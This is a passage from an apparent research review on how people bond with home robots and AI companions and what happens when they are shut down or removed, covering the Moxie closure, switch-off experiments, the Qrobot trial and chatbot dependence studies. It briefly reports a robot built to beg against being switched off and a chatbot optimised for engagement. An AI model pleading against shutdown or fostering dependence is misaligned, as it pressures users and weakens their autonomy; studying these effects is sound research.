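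About as many participants thought the service should have continued as thought it should not, and many were unsure. Opponents asked who would pay for a bankrupt company's servers. Some thought the attachment was unhealthy and that losing the robot would teach children about loss. Even if they are right, that does not justify an abrupt ending. A parent who thinks a child relies too much on a robot would probably not want it to stop working on an unknown day in December.

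Yang and colleagues suggest that regulators require a continuity plan before a product goes on sale, backed by insurance, money held in escrow or a written procedure for the transition. They do not recommend that companies keep such services running forever, but they want robots to retain basic conversation, memories and games offline. They also want companies to warn parents about attachment before purchase. The financial proposals are the most practical response to the opponents' question, since the money would be set aside before the company failed. Offline conversation would have been much harder to provide on a robot at Moxie's price.

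### How much the children suffered

The evidence of children's distress comes mainly from their families' posts. CCCB Lab describes a video in which a girl cries on her father's chest and says she does not want Moxie to leave. He tells her to enjoy the few days she has left with her friend. The scene has a dramatic soundtrack, and later the girl sits with the robot near a lit Christmas tree and a dog wagging its tail.

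Her distress looks real, but Moxie was still working, so she was reacting on camera to bad news from her father, who was close to tears himself. The video cannot show whether she missed the robot in February.

People can also be sad to lose a robot they had lost interest in. The Associated Press interviewed Christal White, a Texan whose Jibo had begun to annoy her by interrupting conference calls. She and her husband were already talking about moving it to another room, yet its "death" still made her sad. Some of the children who wept over Moxie may also have left it unused for months, because interest in other home robots often faded.

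The posts also don't show how many children were upset. Yang and colleagues report that Moxie had reached tens of thousands of US families, and their search found 11 videos. More children may have grieved than the videos show, because most parents do not post videos of their crying children and some may have deleted theirs by August. But the families who did post are likely to be among the worst affected, and social media tends to spread the saddest clips the furthest.

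Autistic children may have had more to lose, since Embodied promoted Moxie as a help for them. In heise online's *Networked children's robot Moxie AI dies because company is bankrupt*, the Viennese psychologist Marion Kern said that robots were becoming caregivers for people who find contact difficult. This is a clinician's reasonable worry, but not a measurement of what happened to Moxie's users. Sara Harrison also covered the shutdown in a 2026 MIT Technology Review report on robots for autistic and other neurodivergent children. The passage reprinted by Longreads quotes a parent who wrote that their autistic child was "devastated" and another who hoped for a couple of days to say goodbye. Both parents posted around the time of the announcement, so their posts show how the news was received but not how the children fared later.

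It is also unclear how many of these children were attached in Ainsworth's sense. Many were distressed at the prospect of separation, and a child who had talked to Moxie every day for two years would meet the criterion of persistence. It is unknown whether another Moxie would have done just as well, because all the children lost the service at the same time and no family could try a replacement.

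No published study measured the children before and after the shutdown, and none has followed the families since. For Embodied's *The Science Behind Moxie*, more than 50 families used the robot while parents completed standard questionnaires about their children's social skills. Researchers could have gone back to those families in 2025, although the questionnaires did not measure attachment. Some US public libraries also lent Moxies for free, according to CCCB Lab. Researchers could have compared children who returned a borrowed Moxie on a date they knew in advance with children who lost theirs because of the bankruptcy.

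Yang and colleagues recommend interviewing affected families once they have had time to recover. By now, parents would have to remember how their children felt two years ago. Planned withdrawals of a robot avoid this problem. *Engagement Is Not Transfer* (Meng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports one with autistic children who had a consumer robot at home.

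## Experiments that switch off or remove a companion

Parents' posts about Moxie can't show how the children would have felt if the robot had kept working or been shut down more gently. Controlled experiments can address such questions, but researchers have run only a few, and some used a robot that people had met only minutes before.

### Switching off a robot after a few minutes

In *It was Tragic*, Oberlender and Erel (2025) asked 40 students to sort screws by length while an industrial robot arm leaned in and nodded as if interested. After about two minutes, a researcher asked each student to press the power switch to "prevent overheating". For half the students, chosen at random, all the motors cut out at once, as they do in most robots, and the arm collapsed. For the other half, the arm slowly folded in on itself, as if falling asleep, before the power went off.

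The researchers then asked the students to describe the experience. Of the 20 who saw the arm collapse, 17 used negative terms such as "dying" or "lifeless", compared with three of the 20 who saw it fold. Most of the others said it had gone to sleep or returned to its place. Students who saw the arm fold also rated it more intelligent, more alive and more likeable, though the difference in likeability was borderline.

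Calling a robot "dead" is weak evidence of sadness, since people say the same of a phone battery. However, 11 of the 14 students who talked about their reaction to the collapse described a negative one, so the abrupt ending was probably less pleasant to watch. Because all 40 students switched the arm off, there was no comparison group whose arm stayed on, and the experiment can't show whether losing the robot upset anyone.

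Oberlender and Erel treat the higher ratings as a benefit of the gentle shutdown. For a child's companion, higher ratings could be a drawback, because a robot that seems more alive as it shuts down may be harder to think of as a machine afterwards. Jibo's farewell speech carried the same risk.

The method goes back to *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!* (Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues, 2007). Participants spent eight minutes playing Mastermind, a code-breaking game, with a tabletop robot called iCat, which gave either good or poor advice and was either polite or pushy. Participants were warned that switching the robot off would erase its memory and personality forever. When they went to switch it off, it begged to stay on, and its speech slowed as they turned the dial.

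All 38 people in the analysis switched the robot off. They took an average of 34.5 seconds when it was clever and polite, and 11.8 seconds when it was neither. Bartneck and colleagues interpret the delay as a sign that people saw the robot as alive, but some may just have wanted to hear what it would say next. Only eight people met the clever, polite robot, and their times varied widely.

Oberlender and Erel review later research in which some people left a robot on when it protested being switched off. These experiments measure people's reluctance to do something to a robot, but Moxie's owners had no choice about the shutdown.

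### Ending a conversation with and without warning

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *No Time to Say Goodbye*, tested whether advance notice, which companies could easily give, reduces the loss people feel when a conversation with an AI companion ends. Their 26 participants talked to a companion in an immersive setting, and the conversation ended either suddenly or after notice. People who had notice felt less loss, and the difference was clearest for sadness. Notice accounted for about a quarter of the variation in loss that the other factors in the analysis did not explain.

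Warning participants seemed to help most among those who scored high on parasocial interaction. Their effect size (Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores) was 1.55, compared with 0.81 for the rest, and 0.8 is conventionally considered large. But if the researchers split the participants evenly, each effect size comes from about 13 people, and the difference between them could easily be due to chance.

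*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes the high scorers as "more strongly attached users". This description goes too far because a person can feel a sense of social contact during one conversation without forming a lasting bond. The experiment supports giving notice, but it doesn't show whether people with long attachments benefit most.

Do and colleagues' own evidence on communication is less encouraging. They compared Reddit posts before and after 19 real disruptions and found no clear sign that poor communication by the provider made the immediate reaction worse, although the trend in expressions of depression over the next two weeks was worse after poor communication. This does not refute the experiment, because the researchers could only code communication as good or poor, and providers may announce most carefully the changes they expect to hurt most, which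 would hide a benefit of good communication.

Warning people also makes some of the distress start earlier, as it did for the girl in the Moxie video. Researchers who measure sadness only afterward will miss what people felt between the announcement and the shutdown. That gap is short in a laboratory, but it lasted weeks for Moxie's owners.

### Eight weeks without a robot at home

Meng and colleagues removed a robot, Qrobot, that children already had at home. Qrobot is a talking desktop robot shaped like the penguin mascot of QQ, a Chinese messaging service. It tells stories, sets quizzes and shows pictures of characters whose feelings the child has to name. The trial enrolled 40 autistic children aged five to nine who had used the robot for no more than three months.

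After a first round of tests, the researchers randomly assigned 20 families to carry on as before and 20 to store the robot out of the child's sight and reach for eight weeks. They repeated the tests after four and eight weeks and interviewed the children's guardians both times. At the end, they had usable data for 19 children who had kept the robot and 18 who had not.

Guardians rated the children's anxiety, empathy and social motivation (how much a child seeks out and enjoys company). The children rated their own anxiety and low mood, and took a test in which they judged emotions from pictures of people's eyes. The table gives average scores at the start and after eight weeks.

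| Outcome | Who provided it | Robot kept | Robot put away | Better result at eight weeks (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety (lower is better) | Guardian | 37.8 → 32.6 | 40.4 → 40.2 | Kept (0.92) |
| Anxiety and low mood (lower is better) | Child | 64.0 → 40.2 | 69.2 → 68.8 | Kept (2.30) |
| Social motivation | Guardian | 35.1 → 30.2 | 32.8 → 41.2 | Put away (1.75) |
| Reading emotions | Child's test | 13.8 → 13.3 | 13.8 → 16.6 | Put away (1.08) |
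| Empathy | Guardian | 37.4 → 34.9 | 34.8 → 40.6 | Put away (0.90) |

Anxiety hardly changed among the children who lost the robot. The two groups differed at the end because the children who kept it became less anxious. One guardian said that the child had asked a few times where the robot was but adapted after about a week. The researchers did not repeat the questionnaires until the fourth week, so they could easily have missed a bad first week.

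The children without the robot did better on all three social measures. One mother in that group said that in the third week her son began bringing her a picture book and asking her to read. A mother in the other group said her son still retreated to a corner with the robot when guests came.

Most of these results depend on reports from guardians who knew whether the robot was in use. A parent who has put the robot away for a study of social skills may watch more closely for signs of progress. The group without the robot also did better on the emotion test, which is less open to this bias because researchers scored the children's answers. But the test uses pictures of eyes, and a child can do well on it without knowing how to respond when a sister cries.

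The children who kept the robot were supposed to carry on as before, yet their own scores for anxiety and low mood fell from 64 to 46 in the first four weeks. If the robot was calming them, much of the benefit should have appeared before the trial began. The effect may build up slowly, or families may have used the robot more once they had joined a study about it, but Qrobot kept no logs that could show which explanation is right. Meng and colleagues treat the children's ratings as exploratory, partly because 28 of the 40 needed someone to read the questions aloud.

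The children who lost the robot also had a longer average autism history at the start, about 21 months compared with 15 for the others, and may have been more ready to turn to people. Adjusting for this difference did not change the main conclusions. With so few children, though, the true effects could be much smaller than those in the table.

Even if the measurements are right, they reflect both the robot's removal and whatever the families did instead. Eleven of the 18 guardians described more shared activities, such as reading or playing outdoors, and nine mentioned more television or tablet use. The children may have progressed because the robot had been holding them back or because they received more attention. An adult who lives alone and loses a companion may have nobody to provide that attention.

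### One trial in two papers

*Beyond Usability* (Meng, Long and colleagues, 2026) also reports an eight-week withdrawal study with Qrobot that had the same result, but it is almost certainly the same trial. Both papers quote several guardians with the same participant numbers and almost the same words, and most of the average scores are identical.

Some figures in *Beyond Usability* differ from those in the main report. It says that 44 children enrolled and 40 finished, 19 with the robot and 21 without, although its own list of participants shows 20 in each group. It also reports an average final social motivation score of 37.2 for the children without the robot, while the main report gives 41.2. The published test statistic for that result fits the main report's group sizes of 19 and 18, not 19 and 21.

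The lower average would reduce the effect on social motivation from 1.75 to about 1.3, which is still large. Until the researchers explain the discrepancy, that result deserves less confidence than its size would otherwise justify. The two papers count as one piece of evidence.

### Two weeks without ChatGPT

Adults also turned to other people in a much larger experiment. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, and blocked their access to more than 30 assistants. Loneliness fell slightly more in the two-week group, by 0.10 standard deviations, and that group reported more in-person contact. The two groups did not differ significantly in emotional state. Some people in the two-week group said they had asked friends, relatives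 or colleagues questions they would otherwise have put to the AI.

The difference in loneliness was still there two weeks after the experiment. It was 0.16 standard deviations, although only 442 people answered that survey.

These results are weak evidence about the effects of losing a companion. About 84% of the participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, and a fifth had never used AI for social purposes. All of them had agreed to give it up for $40 a week, which someone deeply attached to a companion would probably have refused. People who had held an account for longer had a larger drop in loneliness, but people can keep an account for years out of habit as easily as out of attachment.

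### How a temporary removal differs from a permanent loss

These experiments assigned participants at random, so they can support causal claims that the stories of AIBO and Moxie owners cannot. But an experiment shows only the effect of what differed between its groups. Oberlender and Erel varied the robot's last movement, and Kim and colleagues varied the warning. Nobody in either experiment kept the machine, so neither measured the effect of losing it. The trials with Qrobot and ChatGPT came closer to measuring that effect, but their participants could have the machine back afterwards.

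In *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), an analysis of users' accounts of losing AI companions, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn found that reactions depended partly on how final people thought the change was, what they thought had caused it and how much control they felt they had. The Qrobot trial was mild in all these respects, because the robot was put in a cupboard only temporarily, the family had agreed to it, and a guardian who saw lasting distress could pause the trial. Replika's users had no such safeguards when its maker removed erotic role-play.

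The people in these experiments had also had little time to become attached. According to *Beyond Usability*, the researchers limited earlier use of Qrobot to three months partly because taking the robot from a child who depended on it would be ethically risky. That was the right decision, but it excluded the children whose reactions would reveal the most about long-term attachment. In the Dutch study of the talking rabbit, even six months was too short for most people to become attached.

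Losing a companion after several years is therefore probably more distressing, at least for people who are attached to it, but nobody can calculate how much more from experiments that involved two minutes with a robot arm or eight weeks without a toy penguin. Some users may have lost interest by then, as many robot owners did. Others may have told the companion things they have told nobody else, and would lose the only conversation partner that could refer back to them.

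Researchers could get closer to a removal experiment without taking a companion away from anyone who would otherwise have kept it. When a provider has already decided to retire a model, it could survey users before the announcement, then let a randomly chosen group keep the model for an extra three months. During those months, researchers could compare people who had lost their companion with those who still had theirs. They could also give some users longer notice than others, and survey everyone again a year later.

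## What the household record predicts for AI companions

Nobody has yet run a long experiment to show what attached users go through when they permanently lose an AI companion. Until someone does, the household studies are a reasonable source of predictions. A useful prediction must be testable and rest on a feature that the old and new devices share. For example, families kept a reading robot partly because leaving it on a shelf took no effort, so we can't use that to predict how long people will pay for an app.

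### Why people might respond in the same way

The main argument for applying the household findings to AI companions is that people respond socially to a few simple cues, whatever produces them. Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass made this case in 1996, and researchers call it the "computers are social actors" paradigm. Griffin and Powell use it to explain bonds with smart speakers. In their account, a name and a human-like voice lead people to treat the speaker as a social being. People find talking to it rewarding, and after many repetitions some form a relationship with it. Griffin and Powell are surprised at how intense these relationships can be, given how little a smart speaker can say compared with a chatbot. If they are right about the process, it should also apply to chatbots, which provide the same cues in a stronger form.

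Sherry Turkle, an MIT sociologist who began studying robot toys in 1997, calls such cues "Darwinian buttons". *Authenticity in the age of digital companions* (Turkle, 2007) gives eye contact and following a person's movements as examples. It also describes an attempt to weaken their effect. In 2001, 30 children aged five to 13 met Cog, a humanoid robot at MIT. Its main developer then spent about half an hour showing each child that Cog was a long list of instructions on a computer screen. Within minutes, the children were again treating it as a playmate and competing for its attention.

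Adults who know that a chatbot is software may therefore still respond to it socially. But playing with the robot Cog was not attachment, and people also say "thank you" to smart speakers they would never miss. The argument from social cues is a stronger reason to expect that AI companions will seem like someone than to expect that people will grieve for them.

Kate Darling, who studies the ethics of robots, argues in *The New Breed* (2021) that we should compare robots with animals instead of people. Humans have used animals for work, war and company, and have loved some while treating others as equipment. The comparison fits household devices fairly well, since the Roomba resembles a working animal and AIBO resembles a pet. If it also fits AI companions, they will fill a similar range of roles, and people will be able to love one without giving up human relationships, as dog owners do.

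Turkle has often heard people compare robots with pets. In the London Review of Books (2006), she described a woman who stroked and consoled a robot seal after her son had stopped seeing her. Turkle knew that the seal understood nothing, though she did not know what a pet might sense at such a moment. In *Alone Together*, she adds that people who talk to their pets are mostly thinking aloud and do not wait for the animal to confirm their ideas.

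The point about thinking aloud matters more for AI companions because a chatbot, unlike a dog, can advise someone to leave a marriage. Darling's comparison is therefore more convincing for AIBO than for a system that can reply.

### Why AI companions might be different

Conversation and memory should make bonds with AI companions stronger and more common, because users complained that smart speakers had too little of either. Both also encourage people to confide. Jonathan, a 74-year-old nursing home resident whom Turkle met, said he would rather tell very private things to a computer than to a person, who might ridicule him. He confided in My Real Baby, a robot doll, even though it could not follow what he said. A companion that answers relevantly would give someone like him more reason to talk and more to lose.

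Constant availability could change the kind of bond people form with AI companions. Khan and Blagrove give the example of a distressed user who is tired and alone at three in the morning. A phone is usually within reach at that hour, so AI companions may meet Ainsworth's security criterion more often than the household devices did.

Companies also have a stronger motive to keep people talking. The maker of a robot vacuum cleaner earns most of its money from the initial sale, whereas a subscription service earns more the longer its users stay. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* notes that the developers of XiaoIce, a popular Chinese chatbot, explicitly optimised it for engagement. The paper also argues that relationships with AI companions have no natural endpoint. The Toronto children outgrew their reading robot when they learned to read, but a chatbot can move on to new subjects as its user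 grows up.

The lack of a body, by contrast, should weaken attachment to AI companions. According to Turkle, the roboticist Cory Kidd found that people felt more strongly about robots than about characters on a screen. *The AI experts behind this adorable robot say it's not a pet* (Banino, 2026) describes the Familiar, a furry prototype that Colin Angle, the former head of iRobot, unveiled in May 2026. Its makers present it as an AI companion whose personality develops along with the relationship. If it goes on sale, researchers could test how much a body matters by comparing its owners with people who use a companion app.

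### Six predictions

| Prediction | What it depends on | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Most users lose interest or settle into practical use, and a minority bond strongly | People tire of a companion even if it always has something new to say | After a year, most of an ordinary group of new users are attached, or almost none are |
| 2. Usefulness keeps people using a system, so bonds also form with general assistants | One system handles both chores and personal talk | Nearly everyone attached to an assistant went to it for company from the start |
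| 3. People bond with a particular individual and its history, so altering it can hurt as much as removing it | Users recognise their companion by its manner and memories | Attached users readily accept a blank replacement, or mind even large alterations far less than removal |
| 4. Isolated people bond more | The companion is good enough to feel like company | Isolation before first use does not predict who bonds |
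| 5. Warning, repair and ritual soften a loss, and dependence on the maker's servers worsens it | Users have the time and the means to act | Users with warning or a way to restore the companion fare no better than those without |
| 6. Other family members check the bond, and private chat lacks this check | Others can see or hear the use | Bonds develop in the same way whether or not the household can observe them |

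### Who bonds, and with what kind of system

Prediction 1 follows from the home studies, in which interest usually fell and few people bonded. The share who seem to bond depends partly on how researchers ask. Hardly any of the students given smart speakers called the assistant a friend, but in a Chinese survey that Griffin and Powell reviewed, 27% of 418 users saw their speaker as one.

Some owners grew bored with the rabbit because it had run out of new things to do. A language model will not run out as quickly, so interest in AI companions should fade more slowly and a larger minority of users should become attached. If a majority become attached, the old devices lost people because they were limited, and the first prediction fails. To test this, researchers would have to follow everyone who signs up, including those who leave in the first week.

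In the second prediction, "usefulness" has to mean help with practical tasks, such as writing emails or planning meals. If company also counted as a use, everyone who keeps a companion would find it useful, and no evidence could disprove the prediction. In the home studies, people kept using Roombas and smart speakers because they were practical, but that practical value rarely led to affection.

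The robot diet coach that Kidd built is a closer match for a general assistant. It was small, with a simple face, and it discussed food and exercise with dieters in their homes for about six weeks. Turkle retells two of the cases. Rose named hers Maya, talked to it every day and avoided Kidd's calls when he wanted it back. She kept it for two extra weeks, then followed him to his car to check that it was safely strapped in. Gordon, a professor, wedged his behind a sofa and later objected to a questionnaire that asked whether the robot was "sincere". He eventually admitted that he called it Ingrid and had moved it to his bedroom to talk to it in private.

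Turkle concludes that when a sociable robot arrives to do a job, "people attach". Kidd drew no experimental lessons from these stories, and he was right, because two striking cases don't show how often people attach. Doing a job is also not enough to create attachment. Khan and Blagrove cite an early study in which infants did not reliably attach to the person who did most of their routine care. Practical use probably matters because it brings people back often enough for personal conversation to begin, which is possible with a general assistant but was not with a Roomba. A smaller share of users should therefore form bonds with assistants than with companion apps, though assistants could produce more bonds overall because so many people use them.

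The fourth prediction has a plausible mechanism. Griffin and Powell draw on a theory by the psychologist Nicholas Epley and colleagues, in which the need for social connection is one of three things that lead people to see human qualities in objects. The lonelier students in the smart speaker study were warmer towards the assistant. But Griffin and Powell also cite a study in which extraverted and conscientious people were more likely to find their speakers socially attractive. Turkle dislikes the idea that only desperate people bond with robots, and says that Rose lived with her husband and had a sunny personality.

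Better conversation could weaken the link between isolation and attachment, even as more people become attached. Machines that talk badly may appeal mainly to people with few alternatives, but better conversation may also attract people with plenty of friends. Researchers have to measure isolation before people start using a companion. Otherwise they cannot tell whether lonely people sought it out or users became lonelier.

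### Changing a companion or losing it

The third prediction rests partly on the AIBO owners who wanted to keep the scratches on their robots. Turkle found something similar among 30 schoolchildren who took home Furbies, furry toys that chatter. When the toys began to break, most of the children refused a replacement and wanted their own Furby "cured". Most were also convinced that they had taught it English, but every Furby starts out with an invented language and gradually switches to English, so part of the shared history that made their Furby special was an illusion.

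Knowing how a machine works does not always prevent attachment to it. Cynthia Breazeal led the team that built Kismet, a robot head that responded to faces and voices, and was its chief programmer. When she finished her doctorate, Kismet had to stay at MIT. She told Turkle that she felt a sharp sense of loss, and that building another would not be the same.

An AI companion has no physical body, so its user can recognise it only by its name, on-screen appearance, voice, manner and memories. A change to its manner or memories should therefore be more disturbing than a repair was to an AIBO's owner, who could still see the same dog. Copying the chat history into a new model should prevent much of the distress if users feel that the history makes the companion theirs. If they care more about how it talks, the new model may seem like a stranger who knows private things about them.

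Some people will not notice a change, just as most people in the 18-month study did not notice when researchers swapped their robots. The prediction applies only to people who were already attached. Researchers have to identify them before the change, because if they ask afterwards, they may count anyone who complains as attached.

The three remedies in the fifth prediction (warning, repair and ritual) are not equally well supported. One small experiment supports warning, and repair clearly helped the AIBO owners who got their robots back. The evidence for ritual is weakest because nobody measured its effect on owners' grief. Ritual may also work less well for AI companions, which have no body to place on an altar, although users could hold a last conversation or save their chats.

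Like Moxie, AI companions usually depend on remote servers. But a company that retires a model may still have a working copy, whereas Sony could not repair old AIBOs once the parts had run out. Users who know this will probably see the loss as a decision the company could reverse, so they are likely to campaign harder than AIBO owners did.

Turkle faced a small version of the problem when she tried to collect her robot dolls from nursing homes. Residents were evasive or said the dolls were "lost". She let people keep them where possible and bought more.

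### What other people can see

The sixth prediction has the least evidence. In the household studies, parents sometimes intervened, as when the mother in Milan put the speaker in a drawer, but nobody compared families who could observe a bond with families who could not. Being observed may also lead people to hide a bond instead of loosening it. Many of the older people Turkle studied worried that others would think they were crazy for talking to a robot. Jonathan kept his doll in a closet so he could talk to it alone.

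Private chat makes it easy to hide an AI companion, so a bond with one should be able to grow stronger before anyone else notices. A simple survey can't establish whether privacy strengthens the bond, because people who are heavily dependent have more reason to hide their use. Researchers would have to start with new users and record who else knew about the companion before a bond formed.

### Does a bond with a machine displace people?

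Turkle thinks the danger goes beyond secrecy. She argues that robots which ask for care make people want to nurture them and imagine that the robot cares in return. Since the robot demands little and rarely disappoints, people may settle for it and come to find human relationships too hard. Interviewed about chatbots in *My chatbot is my boyfriend. What's the harm?* (Laine Perfas, 2026), Turkle said that generative AI had "reanimated" the earlier robot toys, and called a chatbot's use of the first person its "original sin". *Artificial Intimacy* (Cooperman, 2026) reports that she contrasts chatbots with cars that people name, where people project a personality onto an object that does not claim to have one.

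*Alone Together* describes Edna, an 82-year-old whose two-year-old great-granddaughter, Amy, was visiting when researchers brought a My Real Baby doll. Edna spent most of the next hour with the doll and ignored Amy, who kept trying to get her attention. When Amy offered her a cookie, Edna told her to be quiet because "the baby's sleeping".

This is upsetting to read, but it was Edna's first hour with a new and surprising toy. At the end of it she said she felt no connection to the doll, gave it back and resumed looking after her guests. She may have said so out of embarrassment, but novelty could explain the whole episode. One of Turkle's students remarked that if Edna had ignored Amy for a beautiful cat, people would have been amused and suggested putting the cat in the yard. Turkle's informal cases are also hard to check. In her 2007 article, a resident named Andy is 74 and says that his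 doll resembles his ex-wife Rose. In the book he is 76 and his ex-wife is Edith. Turkle may have changed details to protect him, but a reader can't tell which ones to rely on.

Turkle's own observations also support a reply like Darling's, that a bond with a machine can exist alongside human ones. When the nursing home residents could choose between a robot and a researcher, most chose the researcher. Turkle believes Andy, too, would rather have talked to a person, but his children no longer visited, so he talked to the doll. She thinks Jonathan, however, would have preferred the robot even if he had had company.

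A machine can also displace people even when its user doesn't prefer it to them. Tim, whose mother lived in one of the nursing homes, was grateful that her robot seal made it "easier to walk out that door". If visitors feel less guilty about leaving, they may leave sooner or visit less often. A study that measured only his mother's preferences would miss this.

AI companions are more likely to displace human contact than the robots in Turkle's fieldwork, because they are better company and people can use them all day. To test this, researchers could randomly give some people a companion and compare both groups' contact with friends and relatives over a year, including how often others contacted them. If contact did not fall, even among those who bonded with the companion, that would be strong evidence against the displacement argument. Turkle would still object that nobody in the machine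 cares about the person, but that objection is about what a relationship should be, so counting visits cannot refute it.

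## Dependence among people who use AI companions

Only a small share of chatbot users seem to become dependent on chatbots. Many more confide in a chatbot, think of it as a friend or feel a little sad when a conversation ends. Researchers sometimes count these milder signs as dependence too, so estimates of dependence range from 6% to well over a third.

### How many users are dependent

Suh, Hadley and Saha's *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) reports a survey of 114 US adults a year after they took part in a five-week experiment. One group had talked to a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Pi for at least ten minutes a day about topics like stress and personal struggles, while another group had used AI as usual. The first group grew more attached to the chatbot, but neither group became measurably more dependent on AI. A year later, the researchers found no reliable difference between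 the groups.

In the follow-up, people rated ten statements about problematic use, which Suh and colleagues define as use that a person finds hard to regulate and that interferes with other parts of life. This is nearly the same as dependence. The original scale covers problems such as preoccupation, lost sleep and hiding one's use from others. Only seven people (6.1%) scored above the midpoint, and no one's average reached "somewhat agree".

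Because the sample was small, the true share could be anywhere from about 3% to 12%, even if chance were the only source of error. The 35 people who did not return for the follow-up were more impulsive and more likely to have a mental health condition than those who did, so the follow-up may have missed some of the worst cases. Suh and colleagues also left out two of the scale's original statements because they overlapped with another questionnaire. Those statements covered anxiety when the chatbot is unavailable and failed attempts to cut down, which are two of the clearest signs of dependence. The participants used AI for many different purposes, and the share could well be higher among users of companion apps.

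In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) asked 2,028 adults, a sample that matched the UK census, to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They altered the model's internal workings to produce five versions, from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking, and randomly assigned each person to one. After each conversation, participants rated how engaging and likeable the chatbot was, and once a week they rated how sad they felt when conversations ended. In 23% of participants, sadness grew while liking fell. The researchers call this a signal of dependency, because in addiction people can want something more while enjoying it less.

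That label is too strong, because people could fit the profile without finding the chatbot hard to give up or being harmed by it. About a quarter of people would have fitted it even if both ratings had changed at random, so the comparison between versions is more informative. For every 23 people who had a warm version instead of a cold one, about one extra person fitted the profile. For those who also discussed emotional topics instead of politics, it was about one extra person in every 11.

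Two further studies give figures for related feelings. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) followed Character.AI users for about a year, and *Do Attachment Styles Shape ChatGPT Usage?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveyed young ChatGPT users.

| Share | Among whom | What the researchers counted | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 114 US adults, a year after an experiment with chatbots | A score above the midpoint for problematic use | Suh and colleagues |
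| 23% | UK adults who talked to a chatbot for a month | Growing sadness when conversations ended, with less liking | Kirk and colleagues |
| 44% | The same UK adults | Choosing to spend extra time saying goodbye | Kirk and colleagues |
| 39% | 168 ChatGPT users aged 18 to 25 | Finding it easier to share struggles with ChatGPT than with people | Wang and colleagues |
| 42% | 331 people still using chatbots after a year | Describing them as a supportive companion | Zhang and colleagues |
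| 4% | The same 331 people | Describing them as a romantic or intimate partner | Zhang and colleagues |

Only the 6% figure measures dependence. The others show affection, trust or good manners. Politeness can't explain all the goodbyes, though, because the odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month as after a single conversation. Nguyen and colleagues likewise found many more signs of overreliance than of harm in donated conversations.

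None of these studies examined whether another chatbot would serve users just as well, so the number of users attached to one particular companion is still unknown.

### Four weeks of talking to ChatGPT

The best-known trial comes from researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined three ways of talking with three kinds of topic:

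- People used text, a neutral voice or an "engaging" voice that was more expressive and responsive.
- They talked about anything they liked, about a set personal topic (such as what they were most grateful for) or about a set impersonal one (such as how historical events shaped modern technology).

The researchers measured loneliness, contact with other people, problematic use and "emotional dependence". Emotional dependence covers distress at separation from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it, so it is partly a measure of attachment.

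The first version of the paper, from March 2025, reported that voice seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence, at least among people who did not talk for long. The revised version found no significant effect of any condition on any of the four outcomes, but it found that people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes whichever condition they were in.

Most people did not use the AI much. The average was 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the instructions required, and the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes. After the first week, the average score for emotional dependence was only 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5.

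Across the whole group, loneliness and contact with other people both fell slightly over the month. Fang and colleagues could not tell whether ChatGPT caused either change, because everyone in the trial used it. Holidays or the time of year could have had the same effect. The trial can compare different ways of using ChatGPT, but it can't show whether people would have been better off without it.

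*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) later reported another result from the same trial. At the start and end, participants said whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a person or an AI. Among those who had the daily personal conversations, preference for a person fell by 10.3% and preference for an AI rose by 11.6%. People who chose their own topics shifted in the same direction, while those with impersonal topics hardly changed. This is probably the trial's most worrying finding, because the shift took only five minutes a day with a general assistant. However, people who say they would rather talk to an AI may still phone a friend when something goes wrong.

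The researchers also examined how people use ChatGPT when nobody gives them instructions. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), they used software to search more than three million conversations for signs of emotion and surveyed 4,076 users. They compared a random sample of people who used ChatGPT's advanced voice mode with "power users", who had been among the 1,000 people sending the most voice messages on at least one day.

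Most users' conversations were neutral or about tasks, and a few users had a disproportionate share of the emotional ones. Power users were slightly more likely than other users to consider ChatGPT a friend, but only a minority of either group did. Phang and colleagues chose the power users by number of messages, so they could easily have missed someone who confides deeply in ChatGPT but talks to it for only ten minutes each night.

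### Whether interest fades

If AI companions follow the pattern of household pet robots and smart speakers, most users will lose interest or settle into practical use, while a minority will bond strongly. The Character.AI users in Zhang and colleagues' study kept using it for longer than this pattern suggests. Of the 439 who answered the second survey, about 12 months after the first, 108 (25%) had stopped, whereas two-thirds of the interviewees with a talking rabbit robot had dropped out by six months.

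The comparison is biased against the rabbit, however, because everyone in the Character.AI study had already used the service for more than a month, and about half had used it for more than a year. The sample therefore excluded people who quit within the first month. But heavy users were less likely to answer the second survey and more likely to keep using chatbots, so the true share who continued may be higher than 75%.

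Among the 331 people who continued, the number whose description of the relationship suggested companionship rose from 173 to 217. Both counts cover the same people, so the rise can't come from bored users dropping out, as the rise in the rabbit's ratings might have. But the descriptions were only a few keywords long, and a language model sorted them. Heavier use at the start predicted that people would continue, but using chatbots mainly for company did not.

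Kirk and colleagues' trial shows more clearly how novelty fades. In the first conversation, people found the warm versions of the chatbot 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to four points, partly because people had begun to enjoy the cold versions more. Yet people's sadness when conversations ended grew over the month, especially in the final week, when they were about to lose daily access. Similarly, the Toronto families kept their reading robots even though they rarely used them.

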